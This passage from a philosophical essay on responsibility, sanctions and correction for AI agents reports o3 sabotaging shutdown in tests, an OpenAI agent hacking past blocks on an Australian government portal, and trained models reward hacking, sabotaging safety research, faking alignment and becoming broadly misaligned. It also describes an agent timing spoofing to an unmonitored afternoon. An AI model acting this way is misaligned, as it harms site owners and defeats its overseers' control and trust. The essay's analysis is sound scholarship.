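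It is harder to say how much a separate system would add. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that users might pay some of the sanctions. If Ingrid has to pay compensation for spoofing, an agent that protects her money already has a reason not to spoof. But compensation only covers the harm, and spoofing might earn more than that, especially when victims rarely discover it. Larger penalties for Ingrid could solve this problem without sanctioning the agent. The case for sanctioning agents themselves is therefore strongest when no person behind them can pay.

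### Copies

All these proposals assume that the authorities can find the agent that did wrong. Suppose the regulator closes the account that Ingrid's agent used and deletes the agent, but another instance of the same model opens a new account with new credentials and starts spoofing again. Whether the regulator has sanctioned anything depends on what the deleted agent was trying to achieve. If its goal was for Ingrid to make money, it has lost very little, because its successor carries on, whereas deletion defeated it if its goal was to make the money itself. Humans often have goals of the second kind, such as climbing Kilimanjaro themselves rather than having a friend do it.

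Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't influence Betty. Alternatively, suppose both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does, and Betty will stay free to pursue their goals. In the first case the law should punish only the twin who misbehaved, and in the second it has to punish both. Sanctions work only if they target the agents that share the goals behind the misconduct, and those are hard to identify in a group of AI agents.

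Tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, provide a little evidence about how models treat their copies. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models have self-interested concern for their copies. That may be right, but the models may also have been reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

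The regulator might instead sanction the whole model by making its developer withdraw or retrain it. No instance could then escape by changing its name. But the sanction would also affect instances that were translating recipes or checking a nurse's arithmetic, and even if those instances can't suffer, their users would lose out. It would also do little to deter an instance that cares only about its own task, because that instance would face the same sanction whether or not it had traded honestly. A better reason to act on the whole model is that instances with the same weights may well do the same thing in Ingrid's situation, so retraining could protect her competitors. Acting for that reason is more like a product recall than a penalty.

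Copies also cause trouble for practices that involve no sanction. If another trader asks why the agent spoofed, and that instance no longer exists, a new instance can read the logs and work out a likely answer. This is useful, but it is more like a colleague's explanation than a confession. A promise never to spoof again is only useful if it binds whichever instance trades tomorrow, which requires a lasting record that tomorrow's instance will read and act on. Reconciliation may not make sense if the wronged trader would be forgiving an instance that didn't do the spoofing. The model's developer may also update the weights, while Ingrid changes the instructions and the agent gathers new memories, until very little is left of the agent that made the promise. Restraint is affected least, since an exchange can reject spoofed orders without knowing which instance sent them.

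### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification ties each act of an AI agent to a human. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can aim incentives at them. They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to provide both. Humans would own it and AI agents would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

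The owner would give a managing agent a secure digital key, and the manager could give other agents tokens with limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Banks and other companies would check the token before dealing with an agent. Whatever an agent did with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own act, so a court would not have to decide whether the copies are one agent or many, and the A-corp couldn't plead that a subordinate had exceeded its authority.

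Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the need for resources. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and in this scheme they would hold both through A-corps. A manager that gave wide permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would have reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents and try to avoid fines.

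The proposal deals well with an agent whose copies all belong to one well-funded A-corp. Suppose there are a thousand copies, each of which can gain 100 by spoofing, and the regulator catches one spoofing copy in five and fines the token's owner 600. Each act of spoofing then brings in 100 but costs the A-corp 120 in fines on average, so copies that share its goals will trade honestly. Deleting the guilty copy doesn't help the A-corp, because it still owes the fine.

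It works less well if each copy has its own A-corp with capital of 50. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects owners from paying more than they have invested. The regulator can then take at most 150 from each guilty copy, its capital plus its profit of 100, so the penalty averages 30 while spoofing brings in 100. To deter these copies, the law would have to require each A-corp to hold more than 400 in capital. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding A-corps to discourage people from creating too many. They also point out that courts can make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital. Those rules would have to be strict, because copying an agent is cheap.

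The copies might also differ in their goals. If one copy uses its token to pursue its own project, the fine falls on an A-corp whose losses don't matter to that copy. The fine would give the manager a reason to supervise the copy more closely, but it would not deter the copy itself. A copy that operates outside any A-corp would escape sanctions unless banks and exchanges refused to deal with it.

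The claim that bad A-corps will go bankrupt is an untested prediction, because no A-corps exist. Bankruptcy also removes the A-corps that lose money, which are not always the ones that break the law, because an A-corp that hides its offences well may be very profitable.

### Sanctions that arrive too late

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, doubt that sanctions after the event influence AI agents the way they influence people. An adult learns what the law forbids, acts, suffers the consequences and remembers them next time. Parents do some of this for their children, and a company acts through people who can learn this way. An AI agent may have read a great deal of law, but the penalty for what it does falls on somebody else, possibly months later. They conclude that such a sanction has "no demonstrated effect" on what the agent does next.

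This lack of evidence doesn't show that sanctions can't work. Arbel and colleagues report that language models in their interactive simulation change their behaviour as the expected penalties change. But the simulation concerns incentives that a model can consider before acting, so it doesn't show whether a court's fine would change how an agent behaves afterwards.

Penalties can deter people who have never suffered them, as when drivers who have never been fined slow down for cameras. But the threat has to reach the agent through its instructions, memory or budget. If the fine reduces the balance that Ingrid's agent trades with, and a record explains why, the next instance can take both into account. If Ingrid pays from her own account and a new instance starts the next day with no record of the fine, nothing about the agent has changed. Blycha and colleagues' argument is therefore most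 persuasive for fines that people pay without their agents being informed. An A-corp might reduce this problem by placing the loss on resources that its agents use.

Blycha and colleagues propose checking an agent's acts before they happen. Software would compare each proposed act with the contracts and laws that apply to it, then allow it, block it or refer it to someone else. This is harder when an agent creates copies, since the person responsible may not know they exist. Blycha and colleagues would therefore also register agents and tie each one to a legal person. Such a check restrains the agent without deterring it. For offences that software can recognise in advance, it seems clearly better than a fine.

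### What a sceptic can accept

Someone who denies basic desert can accept much of this. Compensating victims, blocking unlawful trades and building agents with better goals don't require anyone to deserve anything. Deterrence may be easier to justify for machines than for people. Pereboom allows punishing people to deter others only if this doesn't treat them merely as means. If an AI agent has no welfare and no moral standing, taking its trading capital doesn't use anyone in this way. That would change if AI agents could be harmed.

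A sceptic should be more careful when the loss falls on people. Ingrid may owe compensation for what her agent did, but a penalty of 500 for a gain of 100 goes well beyond that, and she didn't intend the spoofing. Elzein's objection to deterrence applies here, since a fairly harmless alternative may well exist, such as requiring a check on every order.

Deterrence also teaches an agent little, which will matter to sceptics who care about moral formation. Suppose Ingrid's agent finds out that the exchange's monitoring system will be off all afternoon. An agent that had come to see spoofing as a way of deceiving other traders would still have that reason to avoid it. Nerantzi and Sartor's agent would reduce the chance of detection to zero, compare 10 with 2, and start spoofing. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that moral reasons can't persuade such an agent, and say that changing its calculation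 is the best we can do for now. The sanction may even make the agent more secretive, because hiding an offence lowers the expected fine.

Graham stopped mocking the trainee only to avoid eating alone, but on Vargas's view he might eventually have come to care about the trainee. A *machina economica* can't develop in this way, because sanctions change its expectations but not its goals. Agents that learn may be different, since training with rewards and penalties can change what a model tends to do. This would count as moral formation only if the agent became more responsive to the people it might harm, and not just better at predicting what a regulator will notice.

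## Leaving the machine out of it and addressing people and organisations

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI searched for figures on medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, so it tried a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent hacked past the blocks and opened non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age that it had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

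Australian politicians complained to OpenAI rather than asking what the agent deserved or what fine would deter it. Some philosophers think this is the only sort of complaint worth making, and that we should deal with the people and organisations that build and use machines rather than with the machines themselves.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, makes perhaps the strongest case for this view. She assumes that AI systems can't be morally responsible and that responsibility gaps therefore exist. But she thinks philosophers worry about these gaps mainly because they take for granted that blame worked well before AI.

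### A system with faults of its own

Philosophers have proposed many purposes for blame and praise, which Gogoshin reduces to two. One is to make people behave responsibly, so that they do less harm. The other is to get wrongdoers to deal with what they have done, by apologising, making amends and changing their ways. Both help people trust one another and cooperate.

She then argues that blame serves neither purpose very well. Hanna Pickard's work on addiction suggests that blaming people who misuse drugs makes it harder for them to change. Making amends is hard too, because many people who end up in prison are poor and come from troubled homes. If someone can't afford to replace what he stole, others may count this as a second wrong and blame him for it too.

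We also live with plenty of harm that nobody is responsible for. Toddlers, animals and people with severe mental illness sometimes hurt others, and we set boundaries and take precautions without holding them responsible. Even when a responsible adult is to blame, an apology often doesn't repair much. So someone harmed by an AI system may be no worse off than many people harmed by other people.

All this shows that blame often fails, but a defender of Vargas could say that the practice is still justified despite a few bad results, because it makes people better overall. To answer that, Gogoshin needs an alternative that works at least as well.

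### Waller's no-blame systems approach

She takes an example from Bruce Waller, who contrasts two periods at the carmaker Toyota. In the first, managers blamed mistakes on individual workers and fired them. Workers hid mistakes or blamed each other, and cars left the factory with several defects. Later, Toyota treated a mistake as a sign that something was wrong with the process, looked for the cause and valued the workers who reported it. Waller credits this change for the company's later reputation for quality.

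His other example is air traffic control, where managers stopped treating errors as evidence of negligence and began treating them as warnings of deeper problems. Suppose a controller mishears a call sign and sends an instruction to the wrong plane, but no harm results. If she expects to lose her job, she will probably keep quiet, and another controller may confuse the same two call signs next week. If she can report the mistake safely, somebody can change one of the call signs. Gogoshin cites Waller as saying that the error rate fell dramatically after the change in approach.

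Neither example comes with figures, and other things may have changed at the same time. Controllers also badly want to avoid a crash, and a motive like that could be missing elsewhere. An AI company racing its competitors may have reasons to hide a fault even if nobody would blame the company for it.

Still, the approach suits the Medicare case, where much went wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

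The portal was also old, and the Australian government had failed to detect the intrusion itself. Someone who only wanted a culprit could stop at OpenAI, but preventing another intrusion would also require looking at the inbox.

### Control before deployment

Better reporting helps after something has gone wrong, but Gogoshin mainly wants people to take control earlier. She borrows Waller's idea of take-charge responsibility, which people have when they take charge of their own projects, as a captain takes charge of a ship. A captain can have this responsibility without deserving blame if the ship sinks. Gogoshin wants groups to have the same kind of responsibility for AI.

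Her "legitimate stakeholders" are roughly everyone significantly involved in making a system or affected by it. They should fully endorse a system before anyone deploys it. To do that, they need to know what it does, how often it fails and how badly. They also have to consent on moral grounds, which depends on how necessary the system is and whether it serves the public interest. She thinks that if they share control in this way, they can tolerate some mistakes and deal with the consequences together.

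She argues that the clearest dangers come from people who deploy systems too early, give them too much authority or rely on their output without checking it. Part of her argument is that AI systems can't judge whether their own output makes sense, which was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. But more capable systems make early control more important, so her proposal still holds.

The stakeholders are harder to identify, and she leaves this largely open. OpenAI hadn't released the Medicare agent to the public, but the agent could reach public websites, so everyone who ran such a website had something at stake. OpenAI couldn't have asked them all. A regulator could act for them, and in November 2026 the Australian government said it would set one up. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the regulator would be able to evaluate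 models independently and penalise companies.

People also cannot consent to risks that nobody has measured. OpenAI discovered what its agent had done only by searching old records, so an honest statement of the agent's failure rate in June would have left this failure out. Controlling systems before deployment therefore depends on reports of what earlier systems did.

### Should forward-looking blame go too?

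Pereboom keeps a kind of blame that makes no claim about desert. Gogoshin drops even this, for two reasons. First, blame mostly keeps people in line, which is either the wrong aim or one we can achieve by other means. She would rather have real collaboration and sensitivity to moral reasons. Second, we can't legitimately hold AI systems responsible, so blaming them has no effect.

The first reason is weaker against Pereboom than against older defenders of blame. He also wants people to respond to moral reasons and give up resentment. Most of the damage that Gogoshin describes comes from shame, punishment and the fear of both. In Pereboom's protest, we ask someone why they did it, tell them it was wrong and ask them to change. Even a no-blame inquiry has to ask why they did it.

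Her second reason doesn't follow as it stands, because a practice can be illegitimate and still work. It also applies only to machines, so protesting to the company that built the agent may be useful even if protesting to the agent is not.

OpenAI's appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 is a small test of this approach. Jo Briskey, who chaired the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He admitted that its response was not good enough and said it had learned to warn people sooner, even with partial information.

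This is close to the exchange Pereboom describes, with an explanation, an acknowledgement and something like a commitment. OpenAI may have been thinking more about new laws than about what it owed Services Australia, and one hearing can't show which mattered more. But Australians would probably have gained nothing if the committee had withheld its criticism.

Gogoshin's worry seems more serious inside the company. If the committee had demanded the name of the engineer who was slow to raise the alarm, the next engineer to find an incident might have said nothing. It may be best to protest to the organisation and let it deal with its own staff roughly as Waller recommends.

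### Does blaming the machine protect its makers?

This kind of protest requires people to keep their attention on the company. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more we humanise AI systems, the easier it is for their creators to dodge responsibility. He points to everyday words such as "hallucinating" and "companion", which give human qualities to tools that companies build for their own purposes.

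The language in the Medicare case gives him some support. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", which attributes the actions to the models, and the prime minister's office wrote of "a rogue AI agent". But this language didn't distract the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, from the company's conduct. He told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by its delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Altehenger and Menges, who think there is some point in blaming AI systems, could say that people can blame both the system and the company.

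Psychologists have begun to measure how people divide blame between an AI system and its user. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), British and American volunteers read a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system hacks bank accounts to do it. They rated the user and the system separately, on scales from 0 to 100, as causes of the losses and for blame. In the first study, of 50 participants, the system averaged 80 for cause and 78 for blame, while the user averaged 42 and 45.

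The second study varied who had decided what. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, although the sizes they give for the three groups add up to 162. The average ratings were as follows:

| Version of the story | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and orders the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
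| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the system much more when it chose the crime itself, but whether it had also chosen the aim made little difference. They still placed some blame on the user. Someone in the position of Ingrid, whose trading agent took up spoofing without her knowledge, might expect a blame rating of about half the maximum.

A user who only asked for money did much less wrong than one who ordered a hacking, so the lower rating for that user isn't evidence that the machine shielded anyone. Another result is more relevant to Wasserziehr's worry. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants rated it as a major cause, even though it was the furthest from the harm. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user as a cause but not their ratings of the AI. So people can blame a machine without forgetting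 who made it, but they have to think of the maker, and these participants had a story that mentioned the developer. A bank customer who only ever deals with a chatbot may get no such reminder.

Earlier research differs on how readily people blame machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 Americans online and kept 513 after attention checks. Each read one version of a story in which "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions people fell ill, while in others rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

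Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant overall difference to how wrong people thought the action was. Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more. But Carro and Lagnado, summarising the study, note that the robot received less blame than the human or the company. People seem to have thought that a robot could do something just as wrong and still be less to blame for it.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that attitudes have hardened. One is about farming and the other about theft, and the 2026 participants compared an AI with a person who played a different part in the story. When Carro and Lagnado swapped those parts, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. Both studies also used invented stories, so nobody had actually lost anything. They show that many people will blame a machine if a researcher asks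 them to rate it, but they don't show that people should blame it.

### The wish to punish

If people blame machines but can't punish them, they may still want someone to suffer. John Danaher called this a retribution gap in 2016. In Gogoshin's account of his argument, the public looks to the law to manage its urge to see wrongdoers punished. When a robot does something terrible and no human is a fit target for punishment, the law can't do this, and people may lose faith in the law. Stuart and Kneer also mention the worry that people will turn to scapegoats or take the law into their own hands.

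If a delivery robot kills a cyclist and an inquiry finds that everyone involved took proper care, the cyclist's family may still want to see somebody in prison. Their anger is understandable, but it gives the state no reason to imprison an engineer who did her job well. Most retributivists would agree, because they want to punish only the guilty and she isn't guilty. Free will sceptics go further and say that nobody deserves to suffer, not even a careless engineer, whether or not a robot is involved.

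This reply addresses the idea that the gap is an injustice, but not Danaher's prediction, since people can lose faith in the law for bad reasons. Steven Kraaijeveld has tried to debunk the intuitions behind retribution. Gogoshin doubts that this fully answers Danaher, and she seems right, because an angry family will stay angry even after hearing such an argument.

She finds a better answer in Peter Königs, who thinks that legal measures with purely forward-looking aims could satisfy much of the public's desire for justice. The family might accept a full explanation, compensation and a recall of the robots. If they didn't, the government would have to tolerate some discontent, as it already does when a court acquits an unpopular defendant.

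### Agreeing in advance to answer

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, would rather make sure there is someone to blame. Before switching on an autonomous robot, a person would publicly accept responsibility for whatever it did, including things nobody could foresee. They call this a blank check. They first proposed that a senior officer or politician accept this responsibility for military robots, and now extend the proposal to all robots.

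Their case rests on two features of the promise. The person makes it voluntarily, unlike a scapegoat, and before anything has gone wrong, unlike a martyr who volunteers afterwards. Someone who knows she will have to answer for a robot has a strong reason to think carefully before activating it, and she can always refuse.

Maximilian Kiener objects that nobody can fittingly blame a faultless person, and that declaring "blame me" doesn't create a fault. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have acted if the person hadn't vouched for it, so she has some indirect fault, which she accepted freely. But making an act possible doesn't seem to be enough for fault. A woman who vouches for her nephew when he rents a flat has made the tenancy possible, and she may have to pay if he wrecks the kitchen, but we wouldn't say that she did anything wrong.

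The nephew's case does support part of the proposal. The aunt owes the landlord money because she agreed to, whether or not she was at fault. In the same way, a person could agree to explain what a robot did, look after the people it hurt and take steps to prevent it from happening again. Kiener thinks that people involved in developing or using an AI system can take on duties of this kind. A sceptic can accept all of these duties and should reject only the punishment that Champagne and Tonkens would add.

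Companies could abuse the scheme by paying a junior employee to sign. She would have no power over the robot's design and no money to compensate its victims. The promise is useful only if it comes from someone who can keep it, which for most AI agents means the company itself.

### What a model can supply and what only a company can

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a regulator or a parliament, if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss it with the agent and impose a sanction. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which let 25 elected barons hold the English king to account. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

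Kun adds a step in which the forum's judgement leads to changes in the AI. He says that rewards and sanctions are only tools for improving future behaviour. His concept of accountability is therefore forward-looking, although "accountability" often implies deserved blame.

An AI model can supply some of the information by logging its work, and another model can search millions of logs for signs of trouble. The week before the parliamentary hearing, OpenAI said its models were helping it review around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. But the company decides which logs to keep and who sees them. Nobody at Services Australia could have questioned the agent in July, because nobody there knew it existed. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

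Waller's approach suggests that a model could do more. At Toyota, the people closest to a fault were best placed to report it, and the agent was the closest witness in June. If it had stopped at the first refusal and told its operators that it couldn't get the data without breaking in, there would have been little to investigate. Even a report an hour after the break-in would have saved Services Australia months. Engineers can try to train agents to stop and report problems without deciding whether the agents are responsible for anything.

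Discussion is also divided between the model and the company. A current model could probably discuss sensibly why a website's refusal is a reason to stop. It couldn't tell a committee why OpenAI had waited a month, or promise on OpenAI's behalf that the company would be quicker next time. The committee needed Kwon for that, who could be wrong or evasive but had the authority to make commitments for OpenAI.

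The case for addressing organisations instead of the machine is clearest with sanctions. The Medicare agent had no money to lose, as far as anyone has reported, but OpenAI has a great deal. OpenAI can also change the model, which matters more to a sceptic. Anyone who wants the agent to behave differently has to go through the people who can retrain it or limit its access.

Australia's forum was weak on sanctions. According to HeadTopics, police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences. The government responded by planning new rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the 18 recommendations of a rapid review, all of which the government accepted. One is to consider making it mandatory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to prepare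 options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. The government didn't publish the review's findings.

HeadTopics also reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. That would combine Waller's idea with Kun's. A company would have less reason to hide an incident, but would still face a sanction if it hid one.

### What the law already requires

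Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". A California law, AB 316, has ruled out a similar excuse in civil cases since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the driverless taxi had hit Yusuf, the firm couldn't have defended itself by saying that the car made its own decision.

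AB 316 addresses only one cause of responsibility gaps, by stopping defendants from simply blaming their AI systems. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. Ingrid might therefore still escape liability in California.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. This suits a sceptic about basic desert, because it compensates victims without depending on what anyone deserves.

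However, only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of loss, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A public agency like Services Australia couldn't use it, and neither could Matthias's executive, whose only loss was missing a meeting when the lift got stuck.

Australia's proposed offence would go beyond compensation, so it needs more justification. A heavy fine on OpenAI would fall partly on shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the Medicare agent. A sceptic could accept a fine if companies would neglect precautions without one and nothing milder would change that. A fine would be hard to justify against a company that had taken every reasonable precaution and reported the break-in the same day.

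## Whether correcting a model can count as moral education

Oona runs a small hotel and asks an AI agent to improve its online rating. The agent writes six positive reviews and posts them under invented guests' names. When Oona finds out, she tells the agent that people will choose where to spend their holidays based on reviews by guests who never stayed there. The agent agrees, apologises and takes the reviews down. The next morning she starts a new session to work on the hotel's website, and the agent writes a testimonial from an invented honeymoon couple.

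Her reprimand had nearly everything Pereboom wants from moral protest. She said what was wrong, gave a reason and got an acknowledgement, without claiming that the agent deserved to suffer. But the correction didn't last. The model's developer could make one last by training the model, but then it is less clear that anyone has taught the model anything about honesty.

### Talking and training

A language model responds to its context, which is made up of its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Oona's reprimand became part of that context and could influence what the agent did for the rest of the session. It didn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any context.

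A memory file can make a reprimand last longer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave such files to AI agents that did research for up to 48 hours. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and the agent read its file to learn what it had tried and how well that had worked. If Oona's agent kept such a file, a note about invented guests could guide it for years. But the note would help only agents that read it. If the hotel across the road used the same model without the note, the model would go on writing fake reviews there.

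Training changes the weights, and so changes every copy of the model that uses them. Developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the trainers reward or penalise the results. The effects of both stay in the weights until further training weakens them.

### What a penalty changes

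Suppose that when a client wants a better rating, the model can only invent a review or ask a real guest to write one. It gives each option a score, starting at 0. The probability of an option is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same calculation for both options. Equal scores therefore give each option a 50% chance.

The model happens to invent a review, and the trainer penalises it. Training algorithms express this as an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the result was than expected. Let the advantage be −1, and let the step size, which controls how far one lesson moves the model, be 1. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the score of the chosen option changes by:

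step size × advantage × (1 − probability of the option) = 1 × (−1) × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5

The other option's score rises by 0.5. Since e to the power −0.5 is about 0.61 and e to the power 0.5 is about 1.65, the chance of inventing a review falls from 50% to 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 1.65), or about 27%. If the model invents another review and gets the same penalty, the chance falls to about 8%.

This calculation doesn't include the reason why inventing reviews is wrong. The update would be the same whether the trainer was thinking of the deceived travellers, disliked the prose, or worried that the website would catch the hotel. It would also be the same if the model had asked a real guest and the trainer had rewarded it with an advantage of +1.

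Real training is more complicated because everything a model does depends on the same weights, rather than on a separate score for each act that trainers could adjust on its own. A penalty for fake reviews therefore also changes what the model does elsewhere, and the size of the penalty doesn't determine how. The model might become more honest about the hotel's distance from the beach, or it might become reluctant to write about guests at all.

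Rewarding a model might count as moral education even if the reward comes without a reason. A frown doesn't give a reason either, but a child can often work out what it was for. Many models also reason in words before they act, and rewarding a good result makes the reasoning that led to it more likely next time. So a reward may strengthen a moral thought the model already had. To find out whether it did, we have to look at how the model behaves afterwards.

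### Signs of a moral lesson

If training has taught the agent what was wrong with the reviews, the lesson should transfer to new cases. When Oona asks it to fill the hotel for August, it shouldn't claim that only one room is left when eleven are empty. It should still be willing to quote a real guest who liked the breakfast, since that deceives nobody. And it should behave the same way when it thinks no one will check. Ingrid's trading agent is designed to obey the rules only when the expected fine is large enough, so it would fail that test.

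We might also ask the agent to explain itself, but a good explanation from a language model is weak evidence. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared marking schemes that people and leading models wrote for analyses of moral cases, and the models' schemes covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. So models usually know a good deal about what is at stake. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) borrows Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, producing them for the right reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

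*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It sorted the moral explanations of 13 models by stage of moral development. Most adults reason at the fourth stage, but all 13 models mostly gave explanations from the fifth and sixth. Some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged to a much lower stage.

Developers can train a model's explanations and its behaviour to agree. *Self-CTRL* (2026) did this with rules that a model states about its own conduct, and agreement also improved for principles left out of the training. This would make explanations more useful as evidence. But a model can reach agreement by changing either its explanations or its behaviour. An agent that invents reviews whenever a client would benefit could become consistent by admitting this, without behaving any better.

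### Lessons that spread

Transfer can also make a model worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that one of the models, GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers to 20% of the test questions.

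Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models didn't turn nasty in the original tests. Since the code was the same in both cases, the difference must have come from its stated purpose. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request from a teacher explains the bad code without assuming the assistant is malicious.

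Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in November 2025 in a model trained with rewards. Its researchers let the model learn reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program quit before the tests can run. The model then also sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with its trainers' aims. In a technique called inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that this cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

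Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model from Meta and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a model could pass them only by cheating. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Those with permission to cheat otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat, while those without permission behaved clearly worse. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested, so the effect may depend on the model or the set-up.

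People treat permission in much the same way. Someone who regularly bluffs at poker needn't become a liar at work, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing, but a clerk who gets a bonus for cheating customers may well become less honest in general. This evidence suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded act means, which the two-option calculation leaves out.

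This is more than a *machina economica* could learn, but it may not be moral understanding. Before models are trained with rewards, they are trained on a huge amount of human writing, in which people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways too. Anthropic's researchers think that permission to cheat works by interrupting this association. But a model could have the association without understanding why cheating matters.

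A second experiment by Jose and Stastny makes it harder to trust what models say about their values. They trained a model on some 56,000 invented documents claiming that reward hacking helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good behaviour. Adopting this view was supposed to protect the model from becoming misaligned if it learned to cheat. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably and defended the view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models not trained on these documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

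Good behaviour in ordinary tests also doesn't show that a correction is complete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to answer in Python code, the rate was ten times higher, although still only 0.41%. They also tested the models that had written insecure code for teachers. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class, but otherwise looked fine. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

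Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was harmless. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model answered general questions well, but it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip. A person who had learned that poisoning is wrong, or that it is acceptable, would not think the answer depended on whether fish were involved.

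### Teaching with reasons

Anthropic has tried to give its models reasons as well as rewards. Its *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have and is addressed mainly to Claude. Nolan (2026) reported that it replaced a simpler list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses the constitution to generate training material and to rank the model's answers.

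The document mostly prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it explains the rules it does contain because Anthropic wants Claude "to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them". It gives a practical argument for this as well as a moral one. If trainers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and that could affect everything else it does. Emergent misalignment gives Anthropic good reason to worry about this.

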